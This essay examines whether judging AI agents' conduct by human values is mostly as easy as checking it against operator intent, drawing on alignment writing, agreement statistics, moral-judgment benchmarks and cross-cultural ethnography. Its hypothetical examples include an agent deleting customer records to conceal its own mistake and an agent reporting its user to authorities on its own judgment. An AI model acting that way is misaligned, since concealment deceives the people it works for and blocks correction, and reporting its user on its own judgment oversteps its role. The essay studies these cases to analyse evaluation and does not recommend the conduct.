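# Clear and Hard Moral Cases in Judging AI: How Far Evaluators Agree

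## The claim that judging AI conduct is mostly easy

Companies let AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, edit documents, answer customers and keep accounts. Anyone who trains or uses an agent needs to be able to tell whether it acted well, and how hard that is depends largely on what it did. For example, an agent might delete a customer's records to hide its own mistake, correct a spelling error in a letter, or find signs that its user is committing fraud and report him to the authorities.

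Hardly anyone would defend the deletion, which harms the customer and prevents the company from fixing the original mistake. Only an author who misspelled the word on purpose would object to the corrected spelling. People disagree more about the fraud report. Some would say that the agent owed it to the victims. Others would say that an assistant should not inform on the person it works for, or that a program that has seen only a fragment of the books doesn't know enough to accuse anyone. Proof of the user's guilt would persuade some of these objectors, but not those who oppose informing as such.

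An evaluator, in what follows, is any person, group or system that gives a verdict on whether an AI's action was acceptable. A verdict is a judgment on one particular action, as opposed to a general principle or a reason. The deletion and the spelling correction are clear cases: nearly all evaluators, judging independently, give the same verdict. The fraud report is a hard case, because informed evaluators split over it and no further fact would settle the matter for all of them. (Why some actions divide people and others do not is a question of its own.)

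Some people conclude from examples like these that judging whether an AI acted well is mostly no harder than judging whether it did what its operator (the person or organisation it acts for) intended. They argue that most of what AI systems do resembles the spelling correction.

### Two aims for an AI system

The comparison with intent comes from a division within AI alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the ends people want. Intent alignment is the narrower aim. Paul Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, called an AI A aligned with an operator H when “A is trying to do what H wants it to do”, and separated this from the problem of figuring out which thing is right. His definition concerns motive, so an assistant that buys apples because it believes its operator likes them is aligned even if the operator prefers oranges. Christiano admitted that “what H wants”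 is unclear, but he stood by the core of the definition and repeated it in much the same words on the podcast AXRP (2021).

Value alignment is the aim that an AI acts on values that are good or acceptable for people in general. The alignment researcher Seth Herd has stressed the distinction between value alignment and instruction-following, mostly for AGI (artificial general intelligence, an AI about as capable as people across most kinds of mental work). *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* (2025) distinguishes them by what a developer might honestly promise. One developer might say that its first AGI will be safe because it will do what its makers tell it to do, while another might say that its AGI will be safe because the company trained it to follow human values.

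In *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* (2024), Herd thought it would be easier to make an AI follow instructions than to align it with human values, because following instructions “doesn't require solving ethics”. He compares such an AI to a good employee. When first asked to prepare a set of reports, the employee confirms which reports they will prepare, where the information will come from and when they will finish, in case the boss meant something else. They don't clear the boss's calendar without asking, even if they are certain that the boss deep down wants a holiday. Herd calls this approach “do what I mean and check”. By 2025 he was less confident and judged it harder than he first thought, though still probably easier than full value alignment.

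The employee can check because there is a boss to ask. If an agent reorganises a folder, the person who gave the order can look at it and say whether this is what she meant. Her word on that counts for more than anyone else's, though she may not be able to see what the agent was trying to do. The worry about values is that nobody has the same authority over what they mean. If one evaluator approves of the fraud report and another condemns it, there is nobody to ask which of them has understood human values correctly.

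In 2020, the philosopher Iason Gabriel described the difficulty as one of moral disagreement. Following the political philosopher John Rawls, he argued that people hold reasonable but conflicting beliefs about value, and that evidence and reasoning are unlikely to bring them to agree. Even someone who had found the true moral theory could not reliably show everyone else that it was true, so an AI built on that theory would impose values on people who reject them. Gabriel concluded that the task is to find principles that people with different moral beliefs can accept as fair. He was also wary of relying on agreement in written principles. In 2019, Jobin and colleagues had reviewed 84 documents on AI ethics and found that they converged on five principles (transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence, responsibility, privacy) but diverged substantially over what the principles meant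 and how to apply them.

Gabriel's objection to settling for intent instead of values was that operators can intend harmful or foolish things. Developers do not train for intent alone either, since Herd counts refusing harmful requests among their existing training objectives. A commenter on Herd's post went further and argued that refusal training instils little more than a reflex. On this view, more capable systems will have to weigh how a request affects other people, and they cannot do that without a working grasp of human values. If that is right, somebody has to judge whether an AI's conduct was acceptable as well as whether the operator wanted it. The user in the fraud example almost certainly did not want his agent to report him, but that does not settle whether reporting him would be acceptable.

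### The argument in six premises

There is a reply to Gabriel's problem, and it starts from the difference between a principle and a verdict. Gabriel was writing about moral doctrines and the principles that people might share in spite of them. An evaluator of an AI's conduct only has to give verdicts. A Kantian and a utilitarian may never agree on why deception is wrong, but both will condemn the agent that deleted the records, and neither has to convert the other first. If verdicts coincide often enough, almost any sensible evaluator can fill the place that the operator fills for intent. Spelled out, the reasoning goes like this:

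1. There are clear cases of acceptable and unacceptable conduct, and people recognise them across cultures.
2. Even in hard cases, people's judgments show shared patterns.
3. The judgments that people make of human conduct carry over to the conduct of AI.
4. Most of the actions that AI systems take are clear cases.
5. People can tolerate the few hard cases, or the AI can hand them over to a person.
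6. A clear case costs no more to judge than intent does.

Therefore evaluating AI conduct by human values is mostly as easy as checking it against the operator's intent.

Some of these premises are easier to grant than others. Most readers will find it obvious that clear cases exist (premise 1), at least within their own society, but this proves little on its own. Even if there were thousands of clear cases, an agent could still face mostly hard ones. The claim that judging is mostly easy therefore depends on premise 4, which is about the contested share, the fraction of an AI system's actions that are hard cases. That share is probably close to zero for an agent that proofreads letters, but it is much less obvious for an agent that decides which political posts to remove.

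Premise 3 is needed to connect the evidence for shared moral judgment, which comes largely from people judging people, to judgments of AI. If evaluators hold machines to a different standard, that evidence doesn't show that they agree about AI. The fraud report gives a reason to take this possibility seriously, because someone who would praise an accountant for reporting a client might still not want software to do it.

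Premise 2 serves more as a fallback. Evaluators who split on whether an act was acceptable may still agree on the ordering (which acts are more acceptable than others) while differing on the level (how many people accept each act). For example, everyone might think it better for the agent to question its user about the fraud than to go straight to the police, even if some would accept both acts and others neither. A shared ordering helps a designer choose between options, but it doesn't settle whether an act is acceptable, so it cannot turn a hard case into a clear one.

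Premise 5 proposes either tolerating hard cases or handing them over, and each proposal needs separate support. Tolerating them means accepting that the AI will sometimes do things that many people condemn, on the grounds that this is rare. Handing them over, or deferral, means that the AI passes the decision to a person. Deferral works only if the system detects that a case is hard before the AI acts.

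Premise 6 is the easiest to overlook. Even if all evaluators agreed about every action, the conclusion would be false if judging an action took far more investigation than comparing it with the operator's wishes. In the example of the deleted records, an evaluator must find out that the records were deleted and that the purpose was concealment. An operator checking whether the deletion matched their wishes would presumably need to know the same things, so the premise looks plausible in this case.

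The conclusion is limited in two ways. It concerns judging conduct, not producing it, so evaluators might always recognise good behaviour even if nobody knew how to train a system to behave that way. And "mostly" counts every action equally, whether the AI is correcting a comma or making a report to the police.

### How to measure agreement

The phrase "nearly all evaluators" in the definition of a clear case needs a numerical measure. The simplest is the majority share, the fraction of evaluators who give the most common verdict on a case. Suppose 97 of 100 evaluators condemn the deletion and 55 of 100 condemn the fraud report. The majority shares are 0.97 and 0.55. With two possible verdicts, the majority share cannot fall below 0.5, so 0.55 is close to maximum disagreement. The majority share also overstates how often evaluators agree with each other. If it is m, two evaluators drawn at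 random from a large group agree with probability m² + (1 − m)². For m = 0.9 this is 0.82, so nearly one pair in five disagrees even when nine in ten evaluators give the same verdict.

When evaluators rate acceptability on a scale, researchers can measure disagreement by the spread of the ratings, usually the variance or standard deviation. On a scale from 1 to 7, an action that everyone rates 4 has the same average as one that half the evaluators rate 1 and half rate 7, but the standard deviation is 0 for the first and 3 for the second. For yes-or-no verdicts, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the share who say yes, and it peaks at 0.25 when evaluators split evenly.

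Both measures describe one case at a time. A study that covers many actions usually wants a single figure for how well its raters agree overall, and the raw percentage of matching verdicts can mislead badly, because two raters who use one verdict nearly all the time will match nearly all the time whatever they think. Hence chance-corrected agreement, which is agreement beyond what the raters' overall rates of each verdict would produce by luck. The usual statistic is Cohen's kappa:

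κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Cohen's kappa is 1 when two raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. To calculate chance agreement, Cohen multiplied the rates at which the two raters gave each verdict, then added the products.

Suppose two raters each label 10,000 AI actions at random, without reading them, and call 95% acceptable. Both say "acceptable" on 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of the actions and "unacceptable" on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%, so they agree 90.5% of the time. Chance agreement is also 90.5%, so kappa is (0.905 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0. Each rater has rejected about 500 actions, but only about 25 of those are the same. If the raters instead read the actions and 400 of their 500 rejections coincide, observed agreement rises only from 90.5% to 98%, but kappa rises from 0 to about 0.79.

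Kappa has a well-known weakness of its own. It can be low even when evaluators mostly agree, if one verdict is far more common than the other, as may be the case with AI conduct. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, had three evaluators classify 57 clinical trials. On whether a trial had randomised individuals or whole communities, observed agreement was 84.2% and kappa was 0.042. On whether the trial was of good quality, observed agreement was similar, at 87.1%, but kappa was 0.735. Almost all the trials had randomised individuals, while good and poor trials were more evenly mixed. Zec and colleagues treat the low kappa as an artefact and recommend another coefficient, Gwet's AC1, which was 0.881 for the same classifications. They may be dismissing it a little too quickly, because one evaluator never used the “community” label, so there was no trial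 that all three placed in the rare category.

*Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* (Westover, Westover and Westover, 2024) traces the problem to Cohen's chance term, which assumes that raters guess on every case. If two raters call most cases positive because most cases really are positive, kappa counts agreement that comes from their shared knowledge as luck. The paper instead uses Gwet's model, which divides cases into easy ones, which raters always classify correctly, and hard ones, on which they guess with even odds. Two raters guessing this way disagree half the time, so the best estimate of the share of hard cases is twice the rate of disagreement.

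This model is attractive to anyone who believes that most AI actions are clear cases, so it deserves some suspicion. The two raters who read nothing disagree on 9.5% of the actions, so the model puts the hard cases at 19% and the agreement beyond chance at about 0.90, the same value as AC1. These raters share no judgment under Cohen's assumption but are excellent under Gwet's, and we can't tell from the percentages alone which assumption is true. The model also assumes that raters guess in hard cases, but in a case like the fraud report they may hold firm and opposite convictions. If those convictions split 80 to 20, two evaluators disagree only 32% of the time, so doubling the disagreement rate undercounts the hard cases.

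The right measure therefore depends on which premise is being tested. Premise 4 is partly a claim about how common unobjectionable actions are. High raw agreement over a representative sample of an agent's work is fair evidence for it, provided the raters have read what they are rating. But high raw agreement is poor evidence that evaluators would find the same actions unacceptable. Testing that requires taking the actions that at least one evaluator rejected and counting how many of the other evaluators rejected them too.

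## What makes a moral case clear or hard

If a clear case is one on which nearly all evaluators give the same verdict, then the claim that evaluators agree on clear cases is true by definition. Whether clear cases exist, and how common they are, are still open questions. But if a panel splits over an action that looked easy, defenders of the claim can always reply that the case wasn't clear.

Researchers face the same circularity when they use agreement to sort their material. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026), a study of how language models change their moral answers under pressure, tested whether ambiguous questions explained the changes by keeping only those on which at least seven of nine models gave the same answer. That suits the study's purpose, but the remaining questions can't serve as evidence that models agree. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models for Ethical Ambiguity*, Senthilkumar,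 Balasubramanian and colleagues (2024) instead used people's votes to measure ambiguity, including votes from a Reddit forum where users describe a quarrel and ask who was in the wrong. The votes show how divided people were over each quarrel, but not why, or how they would judge a new one.

Cases can be sorted into clear and hard by features that anyone can check before asking for verdicts. The most promising sign of a clear case is that one option breaks a common moral rule without a weighty reason, while the alternative breaks none. The case of the agent that deleted a customer's records is clear by this test, because the agent broke the rule against deception only to hide a mistake. The case of the agent that reported its user's fraud is harder, because the agent broke a confidence but may have saved the victims a lot of money.

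Judging whether an option has anything weighty in its favor takes some moral sense, but it is a different judgment from the verdict. Listing the considerations in favor of an option is easier than weighing them, and two people who disagree about the fraud report can both list the victims' losses. Because the two judgments are separate, the prediction that evaluators will agree can turn out to be false.

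### The MoralChoice survey

In *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) built a set of moral scenarios from ten rules that the philosopher Bernard Gert proposed as the basis of common morality, such as "do not kill", "do not deceive" and "do your duty". Each scenario has a short description and two possible actions.

The researchers instructed GPT-4 to write low-ambiguity scenarios, in which one action keeps a given rule and the other breaks it and is clearly worse. In one, a driver can either wait for a pedestrian or accelerate and hit him. For the high-ambiguity set, they wrote 100 scenarios by hand and had an older OpenAI model produce more in the same style. The instructions for this set required a detail that makes breaking the rule more attractive. For example, your friend is about to gamble away all their money, and you can freeze their account.

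So the two recipes differ mainly in the reasons for breaking the rule. A later count supports this reading, because it shows that a broken rule alone does not make a case clear. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, found that in 544 of the 680 high-ambiguity scenarios, annotators had agreed that exactly one of the two actions broke the rule.

The two sets got their labels differently. Three annotators read each low-ambiguity scenario and said whether the first action was clearly preferable. They were unanimous 90% of the time. Scherrer and colleagues dropped the scenarios that a majority found ambiguous, so agreement on the final 687 is partly a result of this filtering. The set began with 1,142 scenarios, but some were removed as duplicates, so the totals don't show how many were dropped for ambiguity.

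The researchers judged for themselves whether the high-ambiguity scenarios were ambiguous, without asking the annotators, and some of their choices are odd. In one scenario, the question is whether to pay a friend to write your final paper, which few teachers would consider a dilemma. Sauter and Schirmer gave 20 of the high-ambiguity scenarios to 132 people, and responses split more evenly than 70 to 30 on only 12. Each version of a scenario had only about 33 respondents, so the individual splits are rough estimates, but the method for writing hard cases seems to produce quite a few that are not very hard.

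Scherrer and colleagues then put the scenarios to 28 language models. They asked each question in six wordings and sampled five or ten answers to each. A model's score for an action is the share of answers that chose it, averaged over the wordings, so a score near 0 or 1 indicates a firm preference and a score near 0.5 indicates none. On the low-ambiguity scenarios, most models chose the action that the annotators preferred. The exceptions mostly involved games. For example, at least seven models strongly favoured faking a foul in basketball.

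Most models showed no consistent preference in the high-ambiguity scenarios. Seven models, including GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, did, choosing their preferred option in a given scenario about 80% of the time on average. Four of these seven also had similar preferences, with correlations of at least 0.75 between every pair. Scherrer and colleagues suspected that training on human preferences had given these models leanings that carried over to ambiguous cases.

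Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying AI Psychology*, scored nine models on the same scenarios and treated even the hard ones as having a right answer. The best model gave the "commonsense" answer to 74.3% of the high-ambiguity scenarios, and they concluded that models had a lot of room to improve their moral discernment. But if a scenario really is hard, a model that departs from the answer key hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

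By late 2025, models had mostly stopped wavering. Sauter and Schirmer tested 22 models, up to GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 302 scenarios adapted from the high-ambiguity set. For 19 of them, the median score for the rule-breaking action was below 0.5, and newer models from most developers kept to the rules more firmly than older ones. The survey respondents, mostly young Europeans, chose to break the rule 57% of the time on average.

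A confident answer from a model is weak evidence that a case is clear. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) found that models' judgments were close to people's where at least 90% of people agreed, but less so as human agreement fell, often because the models answered "acceptable" where people were divided. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), models allocating a kidney hardly ever used the option to express indecision, although people often did. Agreement among several models may not be much better evidence, since similar training may have given them the same leanings.

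Some models are unreliable even on clear cases. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) placed irrelevant but emotionally charged passages, such as a description of a foul smell, before MoralChoice scenarios. With one small model, Llama-3.2-3B, unpleasant passages lowered the probability of the rule-keeping action in low-ambiguity scenarios, such as whether to run over a pedestrian, by more than 30% on average. The passages did not make these cases morally harder.

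### Where hardness comes from

MoralChoice groups several kinds of difficulty under one label, and more information removes some of them but not others. The most familiar kind is a conflict between values that everyone involved accepts. For example, a 15-year-old tells a tutoring program that she has been skipping meals and asks it not to tell her parents. Almost everyone cares about both her privacy and her health, but people disagree about which should take priority. A new fact can help if it removes one side of the conflict, such as the fact that her parents already know. Otherwise, evaluators can know everything about the girl and still disagree about whether the program should have told her parents.

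Vague terms cause a different kind of trouble. In 1958 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle or roller skates. Hart argued that a general word has a core of settled meaning and, around it, a penumbra of debatable cases that a judge cannot decide by logic alone. The word "deceive" also has a penumbra. An agent that forges an invoice deceives, but it is less obvious that an agent deceives when it books a table by telephone in a natural human voice and never mentions that it is a program. Everyone may know exactly what the agent said and still disagree about whether it deceived. A definition would settle the matter, but then people would argue about which definition to adopt.

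Hart's critic Lon Fuller doubted that even the core was settled. He imagined citizens who want to put a military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. A truck is certainly a vehicle, yet it is far from certain that the ban should keep out a monument. If Fuller was right, people can't tell whether a rule applies without some idea of what it is for, and checking for a broken rule takes more judgment than it first appears. The MoralChoice annotators had some difficulty with this step. All three gave the same answer about rule violations 83% of the time on the low-ambiguity set but only 70% of the time on the high-ambiguity set. (For the second set they could answer "unsure", which may account for part of the gap.)

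Sometimes people disagree only about the facts. Suppose an AI agent that looks after a pensioner's bank account blocks a large transfer because the recipient might be a scammer. One evaluator approves because she thinks the recipient is a scammer. Another objects because he thinks the money was for the pensioner's nephew. Finding out who the recipient is would end the dispute. Under the definition used here, the case is unresolved rather than hard, although an evaluator may have to decide before the facts are known.

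Some of the difficulty in MoralChoice may come from missing context. *Morality is Contextual* (2025) describes the high-ambiguity scenarios as ones where an action's moral status depends significantly on context. Descriptions that average 36 words leave most of that context out.

People also disagree about who counts morally. Suppose a farmer's agent turns down the ventilation in a henhouse to save electricity, and the hens suffer from the heat. Evaluators may agree that the hens suffer but disagree about how much that matters, and more data about the hens won't resolve the disagreement. Scherrer and colleagues avoided this problem by telling their annotators to treat effects on animals as equal to effects on people. Such an instruction can produce agreement, but only by removing the disputed question from the survey.

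In some choices, neither option seems better, but they don't seem equal either. The philosopher Ruth Chang calls such options "on a par". An agent that distributes a town's arts fund might have to choose between a youth orchestra and a mural. If the two were exactly equal, a small discount on the orchestra would decide it, but many people would still be torn after the discount. More information doesn't obviously help. This difficulty may matter less for judging the choice than for making it, because an evaluator only has to say whether the agent's pick was acceptable, and most people would probably accept either. Surveys that force respondents to choose between two actions can therefore overstate their disagreement about what is acceptable.

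Evaluators can have the same information about a dilemma, understand it in much the same way, and still disagree about what to do. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), three annotators judged 100 dilemmas with the consequences written out. They agreed almost perfectly on what would be best for a particular person in the dilemma, with a kappa of 0.92. They agreed much less on what to do, with a kappa of 0.32 to 0.36, and each pair of annotators chose the same action in 65% to 69% of the dilemmas. Three annotators are very few, but the gap between the two kinds of agreement is large.

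### Agreement on verdicts without agreement on reasons

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein had a name for agreements like the one between the Kantian and the utilitarian about the deleted records. In 1995 he called them "incompletely theorized agreements". One of his examples was the protection of endangered species. Some people support it because they think we have duties to nature, while others hope that an obscure plant will yield a medicine. They can vote for the same law without settling which of them is right. Sunstein thought that courts depend on agreements like this, because judges with opposed philosophies still have to decide cases together. (Jobin and colleagues found the reverse pattern in documents on AI ethics.)

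In 1974 the US Congress set up a national commission on the ethics of research with human subjects. Albert Jonsen was one of its eleven members, and Stephen Toulmin worked for it as a consultant. In *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988), they report that the commissioners mostly agreed about particular kinds of research, such as research on children or prisoners, but gave different reasons for their judgments. Jonsen and Toulmin concluded that the members were more certain of their judgments about the cases than of the principles that were supposed to justify them.

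This is encouraging for anyone who wants evaluators to judge AI without first settling moral theory, but the commissioners talked to each other for years, so their verdicts were not independent, and their agreement may partly reflect persuasion or fatigue. The account also comes from two participants with a theory to defend. The commission did eventually agree on principles as well, and its *Belmont Report* (1979) named three: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. Nor did it agree on every case. In 1975 David Louisell, a law professor, dissented from recommendations that allowed some research on fetuses before an abortion. That dispute was about who counts morally, a question on which one would expect people to disagree even about cases.

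Evaluators who agree on familiar cases for different reasons may not agree on new ones. Suppose one evaluator objects to deception because it is disrespectful and another because it does harm. Their verdicts match as long as the deceptions they see are harmful. But when a woman with dementia keeps asking for her dead husband, a care-home assistant tells her that he is at work. The lie spares her from grieving again, so only the first evaluator objects. The difference in their reasons hardly matters while an agent rarely meets cases like this, but a new job can make them more common.

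Jonsen and Toulmin would say that people handle new cases by comparing them with settled ones. This works well when the new case closely resembles a settled one. When it doesn't, people have to decide which resemblance matters, and reasons they had left unstated begin to affect the judgment. For example, the care-home lie could be compared with the deleted records, because both conceal the truth, or with a kind word at a deathbed.

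Sauter and Schirmer compared models with people on the same 20 scenarios, then changed one detail at a time, for instance by turning anonymous hostages into the respondent's own family. DeepSeek-V3 matched people's leanings in 60% of the original scenarios, while OpenHermes, a much smaller model, matched them in only 35%. But for two of the three kinds of change, OpenHermes's answers shifted more like people's than DeepSeek-V3's did. The result is shaky with so few scenarios, and most of them were already hard. Still, it suggests that two evaluators can agree fairly well on a set of cases and respond quite differently when the cases change.

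### Agreement and correctness

Evaluators can agree about a case and still all be wrong. In 1959 Swiss men voted on whether women should be able to vote in federal elections. About two thirds said no, and in the small canton of Appenzell Innerrhoden about 95% did. Judged by the size of the majority, the case was clear in Appenzell, but hardly anyone would now defend that verdict. The agreement was also local, since most of the men who voted in Geneva said yes.

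Slavery is the graver example. Many societies treated it as ordinary, and Aristotle defended it, though he mentioned people who thought it contrary to nature. Anyone who believes those societies were wrong has to concede that a practice can be wrong even when nearly everyone whose opinion counted at the time accepted it.

A good reply to these examples is that the agreement left out the people it affected most. No woman voted in the Swiss referendum. In South Carolina, the 1860 census counted 57% of the population as enslaved. Even if every free person there had approved of slavery, a poll of everyone might well have condemned it. On this view, the historical cases discredit agreement as a guide only when it comes from a selected group, often the group that benefits.

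If a clear case is one on which nearly all evaluators agree, the evaluators cannot just be the people who are easiest to recruit. About 90% of the MoralChoice annotators lived in the United States and the rest in other English-speaking countries. That sample is probably good enough for the scenario with the driver and the pedestrian, but less so for one about family duty or assisted suicide. If an AI agent decides which tenants get a flat, the evaluators should include people who were turned down.

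Adding members of the affected group to the panel is not enough if there are only a few of them. If 4% of evaluators belong to the group that an action harms, and all of them object while everyone else approves, the majority share is still 0.96. To avoid the Appenzell mistake, a panel therefore has to check for agreement within the affected group as well as overall.

Even that is no guarantee, because some women campaigned against votes for women, and people can come to accept an arrangement because they have never known another. Some of those affected, like the hens in the overheated henhouse or people not yet born, can't give verdicts, so somebody has to judge on their behalf. Evaluators who disagree about whether hens matter will also disagree about who should speak for them.

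## Moral rules found across cultures

Premise 1 is that people across cultures recognise clear cases. A survey of annotators in English-speaking countries cannot test this, and most of the relevant evidence comes from anthropologists, who have lived in very different societies and recorded what people there praise and condemn. Other researchers have since searched these accounts for rules found in every society.

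### Seven behaviours in sixty societies

In *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse tested the theory that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. They derived seven cooperative behaviours from evolutionary biology and game theory: helping kin, helping one's group, reciprocating (returning both favours and injuries), being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources, and respecting what others already possess. If the theory is right, people in every society should regard these behaviours as morally good.

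The researchers randomly sampled 60 societies from six regions of the world in the Human Relations Area Files, an archive of ethnographies (anthropologists' detailed descriptions of particular societies). Each society had at least 1,200 pages of reliable material in the archive, and at least one trained ethnographer had lived there for more than a year and knew the language. From this material the researchers took 3,460 paragraphs, mostly about ethics and norms, published between 1704 and 2009.

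Two of the three authors read every paragraph and recorded whether the people described thought each of the seven behaviours was good or bad. A third coder, who did not know the hypothesis, then coded the 1,426 paragraphs that the first two had found relevant. The two sets of codes matched on 8,704 of 9,982 decisions (kappa 0.58). Agreement was best on property (0.75) and very poor on dividing resources (0.14), because the third coder had included every kind of generosity. The coders resolved all their mismatches through discussion. They had disagreed about whether a paragraph contained a moral judgment, but never about whether a judgment was positive or negative.

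They ended up with 962 judgments, of which 961 were positive.

| Behaviour | Positive judgments | Negative judgments | Societies with a positive judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respecting property | 218 | 1 | 90% |
| Helping kin | 214 | 0 | 78% |
| Reciprocating | 151 | 0 | 72% |
| Deferring to superiors | 133 | 0 | 58% |
| Helping one's group | 127 | 0 | 73% |
| Being brave | 101 | 0 | 53% |
| Dividing disputed resources | 17 | 0 | 15% |

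The exception comes from the Chuuk of Micronesia. According to one ethnographer, they admired a person who stole openly, because doing so showed dominance and a lack of fear. Seven other paragraphs describe the Chuuk as valuing respect for property, so Curry and colleagues did not count them as a society that rejects this value.

In the University of Oxford's news release *Seven moral rules found all around the world*, Curry concluded that "Everyone everywhere shares a common moral code." The article more cautiously calls the seven behaviours "plausible candidates for universal moral rules". This caution is justified, because the coders found evidence for only 4.4 of the seven in an average society. Thin records probably explain some of the gaps, since societies with more paragraphs in the archive also showed more of the seven. But finding no society that condemns a behaviour is still a weaker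 result than finding that all of them praise it.

The coding rules also made a positive result easier to get. Coders counted a paragraph as approval if it merely mentioned "property rights" or "family loyalty", so some of the 961 positive judgments barely express a judgment. The near absence of negative judgments is more impressive, because the coders were looking for those too.

### Machine reading of 256 societies

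Coding by hand is slow, which is why the first study stopped at 60 societies. Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, extended the search to 256 by having a computer count words. They made 14 word lists, one for observing and one for violating each of the seven values. The list for respecting property includes "ownership" and "first come first served", while the list for violating it includes "bandit" and "defraud". The authors and five colleagues proposed the first entries. A lexical database called WordNet then supplied related words, and two of the authors went through the results to remove mistakes. (WordNet had taken "member" to mean the male organ and suggested many synonyms.)

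For each of the 9,653 paragraphs that the archive had labelled as being about ethics, the program calculated the percentage of words that came from each list. Region explained at most about 6% of the variation in any of the seven values, and differences between herders, farmers and hunter-gatherers were also small. Some regional averages still differed noticeably. Words for heroism made up 0.91% of the average paragraph about a European society, compared with 0.27% for North America.

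To validate the method, Alfano and colleagues compared it with the earlier hand coding on 2,436 paragraphs. The program correctly predicted whether the human coders had found a given value about 80% of the time, but kappa was only 0.08 to 0.25, depending on the value. For example, the coders had found family values in 138 paragraphs. The program picked out 110 of these, along with 469 paragraphs where the coders had not found them. Answering "no" for every paragraph would have been right about 94% of the time.

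For most values, the program also overestimated how many societies held them. It predicted fair division in 58% of the original 60 societies, whereas the human coders had found it in 15%. Alfano and colleagues acknowledge the problem but argue that the program probably makes similar errors on the new societies, so the true figures there should be close to those for the original 60. This is reasonable, but they did not hand-code any of the new societies to check.

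A bigger limitation for premise 1 is that the program can't distinguish praise from blame. It would give a paragraph the same score whether the people described thought helping one's family was right or wrong. The larger study is therefore good evidence that these seven topics come up in moral contexts around the world, but it adds little to the evidence that people everywhere approve of them. Malik, Youk and colleagues have since built a new version of the dictionary from crowd-sourced annotations, described in *The Extended Morality as Cooperation Dictionary (eMACD)*.

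Alfano and colleagues also read some of the paragraphs themselves and found several apparent counter-examples. Bedouin in one account regarded stealing an enemy's cattle as something to be proud of. Pashtun families in another encouraged their children to steal from other houses, as a sign of self-reliance. Among a group of Greek herders, even the victim admired an animal thief who got away with it. The !Kung San of southern Africa did not value fighting and looked up to healers instead.

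Alfano and colleagues think that these examples show one value competing with another, such as courage with property, and that nobody in them rejects a value. The Greek case fits this reading well, since the ethnographer adds that the thief's bravery did not make the act any less illegal. The !Kung case fits less well, because the passage mentions no rival value that outweighs bravery in battle. Even if this reading is right in every case, people who share values can still reach different verdicts. Two parents can both value property and courage, yet one will punish a boy for stealing a neighbour's melons while the other is proud of him.

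### Objections to the records

Ethnographers chose whom to talk to and what to write down. One who spent most evenings with the village chief, for example, may well have overstated how much the village valued deference. *Gods are watching and so what?*, a study of belief in punishing gods across 15 cultures, lists several weaknesses of research that codes ethnographies. Information is missing in systematic ways, the cultural groups are not a representative sample, and some of the coding schemes are out of date.

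In the Oxford release, Whitehouse noted that ethnographers gathered the material before the theory existed and independently of it, so they can't have been looking for evidence in its favour. That is a good reply to the suspicion of bias towards the theory, but it doesn't address the omission of people whom the ethnographers never asked. Alfano and colleagues concede that the archive does not let them compare men with women, or rich with poor, within a society. If an ethnographer writes that the Bemba have a deep respect for their elders, we don't learn how many young Bemba did not share that respect.

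One remedy is to ask people directly. In 2018 the anthropologist Benjamin Purzycki and colleagues published interviews with over 600 people at eight field sites, including foragers, herders and people who depended entirely on markets. The interviewers asked what makes a person good or bad and compared the answers. The interviewees also played an economic game in which they could secretly break the rules to favour themselves or their community. Those who had mentioned honesty or dishonesty were slightly more likely to play fairly, but the relationship varied by site. So even people who bring up the same virtue unprompted may apply it differently.

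Another objection is that Curry and colleagues found cooperation because they looked for nothing else. The psychologist Paul Bloom, in a comment published with the study, pointed out that people also moralise about sex and the treatment of the dead. The review *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* similarly criticises the theory for neglecting disgust. Curry and colleagues replied that much of sexual morality may be about cooperation. For example, people may condemn infidelity because it breaks an exchange between partners. They expect people to moralise disgust only where it helps to solve a cooperative problem, such as keeping an infection from spreading. They admit that these ideas still need testing.

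Premise 1 does not depend on who wins this argument. It needs a good number of acts that people everywhere judge alike, whatever the explanation. The objection still matters, because the areas that the coders did not search may be the ones where societies disagree most. Honesty is another gap. Curry and colleagues left truth-telling for future work, so their 961 positive judgments offer no direct support for the claim that people everywhere condemn an agent for deleting records to hide its own mistake. (They offer some indirect support, since the records belonged to somebody.)

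### From a shared rule to a verdict

Even if the seven behaviours are valued everywhere, moral verdicts can still differ, partly because each category is so broad. The codebook's reciprocity category, for example, includes both seeking revenge for an injury and forgiving people who apologise. Coders would record approval of reciprocity both in a society that praises a man for avenging an insult and in one that praises him for accepting an apology, even though the two societies may give opposite verdicts on the same man.

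Fair division has the same problem, since both equal shares and shares in proportion to effort count as fair under the codebook. Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban, two psychologists who also commented on the study, described an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as the other. Each player thought the division that paid them more was fairer. The one who did more work favoured dividing the money in proportion to the work, and the other favoured an equal split.

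Sometimes two of the seven behaviours conflict. The philosopher David Wong, another commentator, gave an example from ancient China. Confucius held that a son should not report his father to the authorities for stealing a sheep. Xunzi, a later Confucian, held that a son should follow righteousness when it conflicts with his father's wishes. The agent that found signs that its user had committed fraud is in a position similar to the son's, although it is debatable whether a program owes its user any loyalty.

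Curry and colleagues anticipated such conflicts, predicting that people will approve of uncooperative behaviour only when it makes a larger form of cooperation possible, as when an employee disobeys her boss to report a crime. But evaluators must still decide which form of cooperation is larger, and people who disagree about the fraud report are likely to disagree about that too. The prediction also makes the theory hard to refute, because defenders can explain almost any admired theft or betrayal by pointing to another value it served.

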